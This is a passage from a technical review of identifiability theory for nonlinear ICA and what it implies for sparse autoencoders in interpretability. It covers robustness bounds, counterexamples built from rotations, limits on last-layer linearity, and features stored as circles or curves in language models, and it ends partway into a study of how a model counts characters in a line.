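where $g$ is the derivative of $G$. If $\alpha$ is positive, the pure source is a local maximum, and if $\alpha$ is negative, it is a local minimum. For $G(t) = t^4/4$, $\alpha$ is the source's average fourth power minus 3. This is zero for a Gaussian, so no direction stands out.

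### How far the directions move

Buchholz and Schölkopf add a nonlinear part to the model:

$$x = As + \eta\,h(s).$$

They take $h$ to have mean zero and to be uncorrelated with every source. This loses no generality, because any part of $h$ that correlates with the sources can be absorbed into $A$. So $A$ is the best linear approximation to the mixing, and $\eta$ measures the part no linear map can capture.

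The nonlinear part adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ to the change in the contrast, which becomes approximately

$$\eta v\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\varepsilon^2.$$

Its peak is no longer at zero but at $\varepsilon = \eta v/\alpha$. When $A$ is the identity matrix, the amount of $s_2$ that leaks into the estimate of $s_1$ depends on

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_1(s)\,g'(s_1)\,s_2 + h_2(s)\,g(s_1)].$$

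A general $A$ requires replacing $h$ with $A^{-1}h$. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that, for small enough $\eta$, a local extremum lies within order $\eta$ of each true direction, and that the formula for its position is accurate to order $\eta^2$.

To see how large the shift can be, suppose that both sources have a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails, and that

$$x_1 = s_1 + \eta\,\frac{s_2(s_1^2-1)}{\sqrt5}, \qquad x_2 = s_2.$$

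The nonlinear term has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with both sources. The second source enters $x_1$ with a positive sign when $s_1$ is large and a negative sign when $s_1$ is small. The two effects cancel on average, but the fourth power gives most weight to large values, so the peak shifts towards $s_2$. Here $\alpha = 3$ and $v = 3\sqrt5$, so the formula gives a shift of about $2.2\eta$.

At $\eta = 0.01$ the estimate of $s_1$ therefore contains about 0.022 of $s_2$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.22, but the exact peak is at 0.18 because higher-order terms matter at this size. A coefficient of 0.18 tilts the estimate by about 10 degrees, even though the nonlinear part contributes only 1% of the variance of $x_1$.

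### How the correlation falls

Even if an algorithm finds the right direction, the recovered source still contains some of the nonlinear part. In the simplest case, the estimate is $\hat s = s + \eta u$, where $u$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $s$. Its covariance with $s$ is 1 and its variance is $1+\eta^2$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}.$$

The correlation is 0.995 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.894 at $\eta = 0.5$. A tilted direction lowers it further. In the Laplace example at $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate contains 0.18 of the wrong source as well as 0.1 of the nonlinear term. The correlation is then 0.980, and most of the loss comes from the tilt.

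Both errors are of order $\eta$, but both are uncorrelated with the true source, so they reduce the correlation only by order $\eta^2$. Buchholz and Schölkopf's main result for this model has the same form. It bounds the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which averages the correlations between true and recovered sources after the best matching:

$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\eta^2.$$

The directions can therefore be noticeably wrong even when the MCC is high. At a correlation of 0.99, the unwanted part of an estimate is 14% as large as the true source.

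The constant $C$ depends on the number of sources, the matrix $A$, the values of $\alpha$, the sources' higher moments and how fast the contrast function grows. If the columns of $A$ are nearly linearly dependent, $A^{-1}$ magnifies the nonlinear part. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the peak is nearly flat and a small push moves it far. Heavy-tailed sources can also increase the push $v$.

Buchholz and Schölkopf do not calculate $C$ for any particular case. An MCC can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing once $\eta$ reaches $1/\sqrt C$. If $C$ were 100, that would happen at $\eta = 0.1$. The theorem also applies only when $\eta$ is below some threshold $\eta_0$, which they don't specify. Some limit is unavoidable, because quite different sources can produce exactly the same data when the nonlinearity is strong enough.

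They tested the predicted rates by running FastICA, a standard algorithm, on a million artificial samples generated from five Laplace sources, a random matrix $A$ and a cubic nonlinearity. The errors roughly followed the theory for small $\eta$, but from about $\eta = 0.1$ the error in the directions was of order 1, comparable to the length of the direction vectors. In this setup the first-order shift is proportional to entries of $A^{-1}$, so a poorly conditioned random matrix may explain part of the error. The figure of 0.995 at $\eta = 0.1$ is therefore a best case.

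The experiment started FastICA at the true directions, which are unknown for real data. The theorem guarantees that a good extremum exists and that gradient ascent or descent finds it from a nearby starting point, but there may be other extrema. Linear ICA has the same difficulty. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and no additional noise.

### Rotating a Gaussian by different amounts

If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, assuming that the sources are independent does almost nothing to identify them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case.

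One construction takes any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and replaces $x_2$ with its rank among all cases that share the same $x_1$. The rank is uniformly distributed whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that any observed variable could therefore count as a source.

Another construction takes two independent Gaussian sources and rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin rotates onto itself, and the density is constant along each circle, so the distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussians, even though they are a nonlinear mixture of the original sources.

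This also happens when the sources are non-Gaussian with continuous distributions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes how to stretch each source separately until it is Gaussian, apply the rotation, and then undo the stretching. The result has the original distribution but mixes the sources.

Buchholz and Schölkopf use a rotation that turns points within one unit of the origin by up to 105 degrees and leaves the rest in place. Only 39% of the points move, and their coordinates are small, so each new coordinate still has a correlation of about 0.94 with the old one. Among the points that move, the correlation is only about 0.30. An average over all the data can therefore look good even when recovery fails badly in one region. A rotation that extended further out would lower the overall correlation too.

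### Why some exact guarantees are brittle

One response is to restrict the mixing to a class of functions for which the data determine the answer. There are theorems that do this for polynomial and for piecewise linear mixing. A piecewise linear function applies different linear maps in different regions, as a ReLU network does, so piecewise linear mixing might seem a natural assumption for neural networks.

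Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that these classes are a problem because they are dense, meaning that their members can approximate any continuous invertible map arbitrarily closely. Some piecewise linear map therefore comes extremely close to the radius-dependent rotation. If this map mixes two Gaussian sources, the data have almost the same distribution as the sources. The identity map, which is also piecewise linear, would produce exactly the sources' distribution. The theorem guarantees that exact knowledge of the data's distribution is enough to tell the two maps apart, at least up to a linear transformation. But a tiny departure from the assumed class, or the sampling error in any finite data set, can erase the difference.

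We also cannot say that the true mixing is only slightly outside such a class, because every continuous invertible map is arbitrarily close to the class. But no sequence of linear maps approaches the radius-dependent rotation, so the distance from linearity is meaningful, and a bound in terms of $\eta$ is possible.

Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrated the brittle case with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each data point as a distribution over latent variables and decodes samples from it back into data. They first trained the decoder to approximate the rotation and the encoder to approximate its inverse, until the mean squared error was below 0.001. They then passed Gaussian sources through the decoder to generate data and trained the VAE on these data, starting from the weights that represented the true mixing and its inverse.

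Training started at the correct solution but moved away from it. The VAE ended with a simple rotation or reflection of the data, so its latent variables were the scrambled coordinates rather than the true sources. Because of that starting point, the failure can't be explained by training being unable to find the correct solution. The evidence in the data for the true mixing was too weak to overcome the VAE's bias toward simple maps. This was a single two-dimensional illustration, and it doesn't measure how often the same thing happens in larger models.

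### Mixing that nearly preserves distances

Recovery is robust again when the nonlinear mixing belongs to a more rigid class, the local isometries. A local isometry preserves all small distances, like rolling up a sheet of paper without stretching it. Horan and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent non-Gaussian sources can be recovered from such a mixing, and Buchholz and Schölkopf extended this result to near-isometries.

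They measure the departure from an isometry by a quantity $\Theta$, which averages how far the derivative of the map, and of its inverse, is from the nearest rotation. The proof relies on a rigidity theorem from the study of elastic materials. Suppose that the derivative of a map between spaces of equal dimension is close to a rotation at every point. One might expect the rotation to drift from place to place until the whole map was badly bent. The rigidity theorem shows that it can't, and that the map as a whole must be close to a single rotation plus a shift. What is left is slightly nonlinear ICA, and the final bound is

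$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\Theta^2.$$

This bound also applies only when $\Theta$ is small enough. The radius-dependent rotation moves only a minority of the points, but it is not a near-isometry. Near the edge of the circle, the angle changes so quickly with radius that some neighbouring points end up more than ten times as far apart as before. A measure based on derivatives detects this stretching, but it barely affects the correlation, which is still 0.94.

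When the data have more dimensions than there are sources, the method must first find the representation closest to an isometry, which Buchholz and Schölkopf describe as difficult in practice. It also requires knowing the exact surface on which the data lie. Local isometries can approximate any such surface, so the density problem returns with noisy or finite data unless the method adds a constraint, such as a penalty on sharp bending.

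Some mixings may be nearly isometric without anyone designing them that way. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that for a class of smooth random functions from $d$ sources to $D$ dimensions, the average squared departure of the derivative from an isometry is at most $(d^2+d)/D$. With 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.14 for 10 sources but 13 for 100 sources, which is too large to guarantee that the mixing is nearly isometric. The bound is therefore useful only when $d^2$ is much smaller than $D$.

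### What does not carry over to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders usually work in the opposite regime, superposition, where a layer holds more features than dimensions, so $A$ has more columns than rows and no inverse. The ICA bound then fails even when the mixing is exactly linear. If $m$ independent sources of variance 1 mix linearly into $d$ dimensions, linear readouts can explain at most $d/m$ of each source's variance on average, so the average correlation is at most $\sqrt{d/m}$. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions this is 0.43, whereas the ICA bound at $\eta = 0$ would give 1. The smallest example is Shi and colleagues' case of two features in one dimension.

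An SAE can do better than this limit because its encoder has a threshold and its features are sparse. But the ICA proof follows the peak of a contrast function over linear readouts, so it doesn't cover how a nonlinear perturbation affects which latents the encoder activates, and one wrong choice can change a code abruptly.

The sources must also be independent, and Buchholz and Schölkopf don't study what happens when they are only approximately independent. Features of text, such as Python code and indentation, are often dependent. Dictionary learning can tolerate this dependence if the supports vary enough.

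Finally, the theorems assume that the sources have connected support, meaning that their possible values leave no gaps. If a feature is either absent or present with a strength of at least 1, the data fall into separate pieces. A mixing could rotate each piece differently while preserving all distances within it, and the rigidity argument wouldn't rule this out. The near-isometry theorem also needs a bounded probability density, which excludes a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs. Sparsity helps ICA in one way, because a mostly zero source is far from Gaussian and tends to have a large $\alpha$, but its heavy tails can also increase $C$.

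Other recent theorems replace linearity with different assumptions. Zheng, Ng and Zhang prove that sources can be recovered from a nonlinear mixture, up to a separate transformation of each one, if the connections between sources and observed variables are sparse enough. For every source, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that source in common. This kind of sparsity limits which coordinates a source can affect, whereas an SAE assumes that few features are active at a time. A feature in superposition may affect nearly every coordinate. Zheng, Ng and Zhang's main theorem also requires as many observed variables as sources.

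*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still be recovered without assuming linearity or independence. Suppose two groups of observed variables depend on overlapping sets of latent variables. The paper shows that, under basic conditions on the mixing, an estimate that uses as few connections as possible can separate the latent variables shared by both groups from those that affect only one. It may separate these sets without identifying the individual variables in them. The mixing must still be smooth and invertible on its range, which rules out more independently varying latent variables than observed dimensions.

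Zheng, Li and colleagues motivate this work by claiming that assumptions such as linearity are rarely verifiable and that most guarantees break down under even mild violations. The guarantee for slightly nonlinear ICA instead weakens gradually, though by an unknown constant, and it requires conditions that superposition violates.

### Why unrestricted maps are no remedy

If linearity is doubtful, a researcher might allow any nonlinear relation between activations and features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawback of doing this in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

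One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. To test the algorithm, a researcher applies an invertible map to the network's hidden state, replaces the part that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from another sentence, undoes the map and lets the network finish. The score is how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts after a replacement. Training chooses the map to make this score high.

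Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- different inputs always give different hidden states
- every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
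- the network solves the task

The first three conditions allow a sufficiently complicated map to rearrange hidden states almost one by one, like a lookup table, so a perfect match is not evidence of how the network works.

This proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Still, their experiments suggest that learning one is often possible. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, nonlinear maps scored over 80% on small untrained networks. On the task with names, they scored 100% on untrained Pythia language models. These scores came from held-out examples, so memorising the training data can't fully explain them. One algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and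 colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

Linear maps gave more informative results. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their score roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training, when the model could not do the task. The linear score can count as evidence about the trained model because linear maps failed the same test on the untrained one. Linearity might still be the wrong restriction, but Sutter and colleagues conclude that without it there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

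## Whether training makes activations linear in the features

If linearity is only a restriction that researchers impose, it may be the wrong one. The assumption would be better justified if training itself pushed activations towards linear functions of the features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that this happens in a classifier that has enough dimensions and reaches the lowest possible loss. Their theorem covers the last layer, where a linear readout turns the activation into predictions. SAE users mostly study middle layers, in networks that don't quite reach the lowest loss, so little of the guarantee applies there.

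### What the loss determines

Suppose that each input has feature values $z$ and a label $y$, which for a language model is the next token (a word or word fragment). Zhou and Klindt assume that the true label probabilities are log-linear:

$$p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)_y.$$

Softmax exponentiates a list of scores, called logits, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Each feature therefore shifts the log-odds between any two labels by a fixed amount per unit of its strength. The network receives some invertible, possibly very nonlinear, function of $z$. It computes an activation $h(z)$ with $d$ entries from this input and predicts $\mathrm{softmax}(U h(z))$.

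The effective dimension is the number of independent combinations of features that affect the labels, which is the rank of $W^*$ once its rows have mean zero. If $d$ is at least this large, every network that exactly minimises cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct label) has the form

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0.$$

The proof is short. With this much room, a linear activation can produce the true probabilities, so any network with the lowest loss must produce them too. Its log-odds between two labels $y$ and $y'$ then equal the true ones:

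$$(u_y - u_{y'})\cdot h(z) = (w^*_y - w^*_{y'})\cdot z,$$

where $u_y$ and $w^*_y$ are the rows of $U$ and $W^*$ for label $y$. The right-hand side is linear in $z$, so $h$ must be linear along every direction that the readout uses. The loss places no constraint on the other directions, and $\nu$ is whatever the network puts there.

The part of an activation that does not affect the readout can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the features and arbitrarily large. For example, suppose the activation is $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ and the labels depend only on $z_1$ and $z_2$. A readout that gives the third coordinate zero weight reaches the lowest loss, but an SAE's training loss includes reconstruction error in all three coordinates. The SAE therefore has to use atoms to represent the product or leave it in the residual. At the last layer, a researcher who knows $U$ could project the activation onto the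 directions that affect $U$'s output before training the SAE.

In a language model's last layer, $\nu$ may vanish anyway. There are far more tokens than dimensions, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) repeats an earlier observation that readout vectors trained from a random start almost always span the space. But if the activations also vary in every direction, the equations above imply that the effective dimension is exactly $d$. The Pythia models were trained on the same text but have different widths, such as 768 dimensions for the 160-million-parameter model and 1,024 for the 410-million-parameter one. At most one width can equal the effective dimension of that text, so models of any other width are either too narrow for the theorem or not exact minimisers.

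### When the layer is too narrow

Zhou and Klindt prove that the optimal activation is generically nonlinear in the features if $d$ is smaller than the effective dimension. The network can then no longer match the true probabilities, so the optimal activation for each input is the one whose predictions come closest to them.

For example, let three labels have logits $(z_1, 0, z_2)$, and let the network have a one-dimensional activation with readout $(1, 0, -1)$. The best activation for each input makes the average readout value under the predicted probabilities equal to the average under the true ones. With $z_2 = 0$, the best activation is 1.28 for $z_1 = 2$ and 2.98 for $z_1 = 4$, so doubling the feature $z_1$ more than doubles the activation. With $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = 2$ together, it is 1.51, although the separate contributions, 2.98 and $-1.28$, add up to 1.70.

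Zhou and Klindt tested the transition with eight features, 64 labels and an effective dimension of 8. They trained linear encoders and nonlinear encoders with three hidden layers at widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, using three feature distributions and ten random seeds. Below width 8, the nonlinear encoders always came closer to the true probabilities. At widths 8 and 10, both matched them almost perfectly. The comparison confirms that nonlinearity helps when the width is below the effective dimension, but it doesn't measure how far from linear the activations became.

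The proof assumes that the features can vary freely in every direction around some point. Exactly sparse features can't, because changing an inactive feature may push the number of active ones above $k$. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the case that SAEs assume. But sparsity is unlikely to restore linearity by itself, because in the example with three labels, the activation fails to scale linearly even when only one feature is active.

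### Superposition that comes from the labels

Superposition with fixed directions can be consistent with these results, even though a layer with too few dimensions should be nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt explain how by distinguishing the number of features from the effective dimension. Suppose $W^* = U^*A^*$, where $A^*$ has fewer rows than there are features. The labels then depend on $z$ only through the compressed measurement $A^*z$, so the layer needs only as many dimensions as $A^*$ has rows.

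At the exact optimum, the part of the activation that affects the readout is $Az$, where $A$ has the same null space as $A^*$. The spark condition depends only on which sparse vectors are in the null space, so if $A^*$ satisfies it, $A$ does too. Each $k$-sparse $z$ is then the only $k$-sparse vector that $A$ maps to $Az$.

Here the labels compress the features, since two inputs with the same $A^*z$ have the same label probabilities even if their features differ. In the usual account of superposition, features are compressed because the layer has too few dimensions. But if the labels depended on more linear combinations of the features than the layer has dimensions, the optimum would generically be nonlinear. Applying the favourable theorem to a language model therefore requires assuming that next-token probabilities depend on all the features through at most $d$ linear measurements.

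The theorem also guarantees a unique code only if $A$ is known. Learning $A$ from activations still requires supports that vary enough, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. Zhou and Klindt's experiment, with 16 sparse features and an effective dimension of 8, illustrates the difference. With one to three features active, a supervised sparse search recovered the features almost perfectly, whereas linear regression explained only about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which had to learn the directions from the activations, reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 with one active feature and did worse with more. When only one nonnegative feature is active, every activation lies on one of 16 rays, so the data determine the directions and the imperfect score in that case comes from the learning method.

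Zhou and Klindt made the encoder in this experiment linear by construction and gave it exactly eight dimensions. The experiment therefore tests recovery from a linear activation, not whether a nonlinear network would produce one, and it leaves no space for $\nu$. They also found that easily interpreted neurons in one real network tend to have closer counterparts in another. The pattern held for four vision models and, more weakly, for three small language models. It is consistent with their theory but doesn't show that activations are linear in the features.

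### A loss close to the minimum

Every step so far relies on the network matching the true probabilities exactly. By a related theorem, if two networks give exactly the same probabilities, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and readout vectors span the space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that the activations can be completely different if the probabilities are only nearly equal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy from using one network's predictions when the other's are correct.

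In the first network of such a pair, each label has a readout vector of length $\rho$ in its own direction, and each input's activation points closest to the vector of its most likely label. The activations form one cluster per label. The second network has the same readout vectors shuffled among the labels, with each cluster moved along with its vector. Both networks choose the same label for every input, but each cluster has new neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As $\rho$ grows, both networks assign the chosen label a probability approaching 1 and the divergence goes to zero, while the activations do not change.

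In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The same construction undermines linearity in the features. Let the original network's activations be the true features and its readout be $W^*$. The labels are then log-linear, and the shuffled network's loss can be arbitrarily close to the minimum even though its activations are not linear in the features. Buchholz and Schölkopf bound the damage in terms of the perturbation strength $\eta$, but a small gap in the loss doesn't imply a small $\eta$.

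The exact proof fails here because it uses the log-odds between every pair of labels. Cross-entropy weights each label by its probability, so the log-odds between two very unlikely labels hardly affect it. Language models have many such labels, since only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show what it would take to repair the result. If two networks' logits are close enough, their activations must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence also forces the logits together if both networks give every label a probability of at least $\tau$, but the bound is weak:

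$$\text{squared logit distance} \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL divergence}.$$

If $\tau$ is one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion. With 50,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, the bound allows the logits to differ by about 185 per token. This bound is no restriction, because log-probabilities between one in a billion and 1 span only about 21.

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their activations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal despite the similar losses. In a separate experiment on artificial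 data, wider networks learned more similar activations, which suggests that the training process partly narrows the range of solutions the loss allows.

In the 2026 experiments, which are closer to the theoretical failure, a student network learned to reproduce a teacher's predictions on images. When training minimised KL divergence, the student lost the teacher's linear separation between concepts. Training on the logits instead preserved it much better. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant, so their training doesn't penalise errors in unlikely tokens' logits nearly as strongly as training on logits would.

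### Concepts in text and middle layers

Log-linear labels are an assumption about the world, and it isn't obvious that text satisfies it. Liu and colleagues start instead from discrete concepts that generate the text. Under certain conditions, they show that a language model's last-layer activation is approximately

$$A\,[\log p(c_i \mid \text{context})]_i + b,$$

where each $c_i$ is one combination of values for all the concepts. This is linear, but in the log-probabilities of whole combinations. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. The expression splits into a sum over individual concepts if the concepts are independent given the context, but otherwise it can contain interactions that an SAE with one atom per concept would miss.

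The approximation also requires that the context and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that switching between certain tokens barely changes the concepts' probabilities. These small changes are also the coefficients in the linear term, so an error that is small in absolute terms may not be small relative to that term.

Even an exact minimum of the loss would not guarantee that a middle layer's activations are linear in the features. Suppose the activation $x$ is linear in the features. If we replace it with $\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is invertible and nonlinear, and the following layers first undo $\varphi$, the output and the loss stay the same, but $\varphi(x)$ generally isn't linear in the features. A real architecture may be unable to undo many such functions, or unlikely to learn them, but those limits would come from the architecture and training, not from the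 loss. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Reading features and storing them

The usual argument for linearity in middle layers is that it makes features easy for the next layer to use. Elhage and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that a neuron applies a linear function and then a threshold, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. This gives a network a reason to make features readable by linear probes, but not to store them as the sum of fixed directions that an SAE needs. Garg and colleagues leave open when features can be read linearly without being stored linearly. They also point out that a layer applies only one probe per neuron, so it can't read every feature separately when features far outnumber neurons.

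Even when storage is linear, features that are easy to read may have a dictionary that is hard to recover. Garg and colleagues take nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and store and read each feature with

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two storage directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction it reads. Reading still works because $a^*$ and $b^*$ barely overlap. But an SAE could merge two of these atoms even when the residual is far too small for it to merge perpendicular ones. The probes must also be long, with length about 10 if the atoms have length 1, so they amplify any residual. Garg and colleagues prove that this arrangement can't occur if the storage and probe vectors all have length close to 1.

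Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs a width of nearly order $k^2$. Their proof starts from a table of every probe's response to every feature. The values should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but the table's rank can't exceed the width $d$, and a large table of low rank can't be that close to the identity. Every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes noticeably. By Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have without containing a large clique, some probe must then respond to at least $2k$ wrong features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and when $k$ such features are active together, their errors add up to more than the tolerance.

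For 4,096 features with 40 active, leaving out the constants and using natural logarithms, the formulas give:

| Way of reading | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search | $k\log(m/k)$ | 185 |
| Linear probes, lower bound | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 2,000 |
| Linear probes, upper bound | $k^2\log m$ | 13,300 |

These widths show only how the requirements scale. The upper bound exceeds 4,096, the width at which every feature could have its own dimension. At this size, the lower bound for linear probes applies only to error tolerances above 8.8, although the features never exceed 1. The version for probes with a threshold relies on the same rank result, and its proof covers at most nine active features here. In the formulas, going from 20 to 40 active features multiplies the required width by about 1.7 for a sparse search but by 2.8 for linear probes.

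Interference between atoms can make an SAE encoder activate the wrong latents even when the activation is an exact sparse sum of atoms. Suppose that 4,096 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions, and that an activation is the sum of 40 of them, each with coefficient 1. If the encoder uses the atoms as its reading directions, each inactive latent picks up interference with a typical size of $\sqrt{40/768}$, or 0.23. With a threshold of one half, about 58 latents would switch on wrongly, more than the number of features that are active. A TopK encoder that keeps the 40 largest values would select about 36 correct latents and four wrong ones. A sparse search would usually recover all 40.

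Real features vary in strength, and interference from the strong ones would hide many of the weak ones. A better encoder can narrow the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the encoder's results and those of a full search.

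## Features stored as circles, curves and magnitudes

An SAE represents a feature with one atom, so it assumes that the feature points in the same direction whatever its value. Researchers have found features in trained networks that seem to violate this assumption. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, and the position in a line of text follows a curve. Some small recurrent networks store the order of a sequence in the magnitudes of vectors instead of their directions.

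### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to define one, because any two ordinary features taken together make a two-dimensional vector. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its vector into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

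- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place
- the distribution is a mixture of two separate pieces, one of which always has $b = 0$, like a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis

A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. One example is a feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle. Whichever axes we choose, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are dependent. No straight line contains more than two of the points. Real activations are noisier, so Engels and colleagues score each candidate on how close it comes to splitting in either way.

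To find candidates, they grouped an SAE's atoms by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They found groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each was arranged in order around a circle, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined score. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The radius varies with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

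To test whether models use the circles in their activations, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. At the starting day's token, the researchers replaced the activation's point on the circle with the point for another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they also varied the distance from the centre in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

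No single SAE atom described the circle, but the plane found using the SAE's atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled examples. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the SAE's plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about level.

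GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so the circles alone are not evidence that a model can calculate with them.

### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose a feature's contribution is a point distributed uniformly on the unit circle, and an SAE covers the circle with $N$ evenly spaced atoms. If only one atom is active at a time, a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom leaves a residual of length $\sin\varphi$. The residual is largest halfway between two atoms, where its length is $\sin(\pi/N)$.

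| Atoms | Largest relative error | Average squared length left over |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 5.0% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.02% |

The reconstruction error shrinks steadily as atoms are added, with no sudden drop at the right number. A researcher who sees only a good reconstruction can't tell whether 128 latents represent 128 features or one circle.

Two active atoms reconstruct every point exactly once there are at least three atoms around the circle, but an L1 penalty still rewards adding more. With evenly spaced atoms, the coefficients of an exact reconstruction sum to

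$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

on average. This is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.003 for 32. The gain gets smaller but never disappears.

Rotating all the atoms together leaves the loss unchanged, so no particular set of atoms is the true one. Two training runs can learn atoms at different angles. This difference is easy to see with few atoms but hard to see with many, because every atom in one run is within an angle of $\pi/N$ of an atom in the other. With 32 atoms, the cosine between each atom and its nearest match is at least 0.995. The two runs can therefore look almost identical even though the data do not determine the atoms.

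### A feature whose direction bends

A much milder curve has a similar effect. Suppose that a feature at intensity $z$ contributes

$$z\,d + 0.2\,z^2 e,$$

where $d$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $z$ runs from 0 to 1. At low intensity the contribution points along $d$. At full intensity it has turned by about 11 degrees.

An atom along $d$ misses the strongest contribution by 0.2. Tilting the atom about 9 degrees towards $e$ reduces the largest error to 0.034, because $z$ and $z^2$ rise together and a single line can fit most of both. If $z$ is spread evenly, the best single atom leaves only 0.14% of the squared length unexplained. The bend is then almost absent from the residual and appears instead as a tilt in the atom.

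Two atoms that take turns, one for intensities up to about 0.77 and the other for the rest, reduce the largest error to 0.020. If both can be active together, the error is zero. Put one atom along $d$ and the other along $d + 0.2e$. Then

$$z\,d + 0.2\,z^2 e = (z - z^2)\,d + z^2\,(d + 0.2e),$$

and neither coefficient is ever negative. An SAE encoder can compute both, because each is a linear function of the activation. The second latent grows with the feature, while the first peaks at half intensity and falls back to zero at full intensity. Somebody reading the two latents would probably label them as separate features, perhaps "moderately formal" and "very formal", although the network has a single variable for formality.

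In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Curvature is one possible cause. Giving the bent feature a second atom reduces the squared error by an average of about 0.0005 when the feature is active, and raises the L1 penalty by less than half a percent. If the feature is active on a tenth of all inputs, the reduction averages about 0.00005 per input. Using the same latent for a new feature of strength 1 that is active on one input in 20,000 would reduce the error by about as much. So an SAE wide enough to have learned every feature more common than that gains more from splitting the bent feature than from learning a rarer one.

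### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

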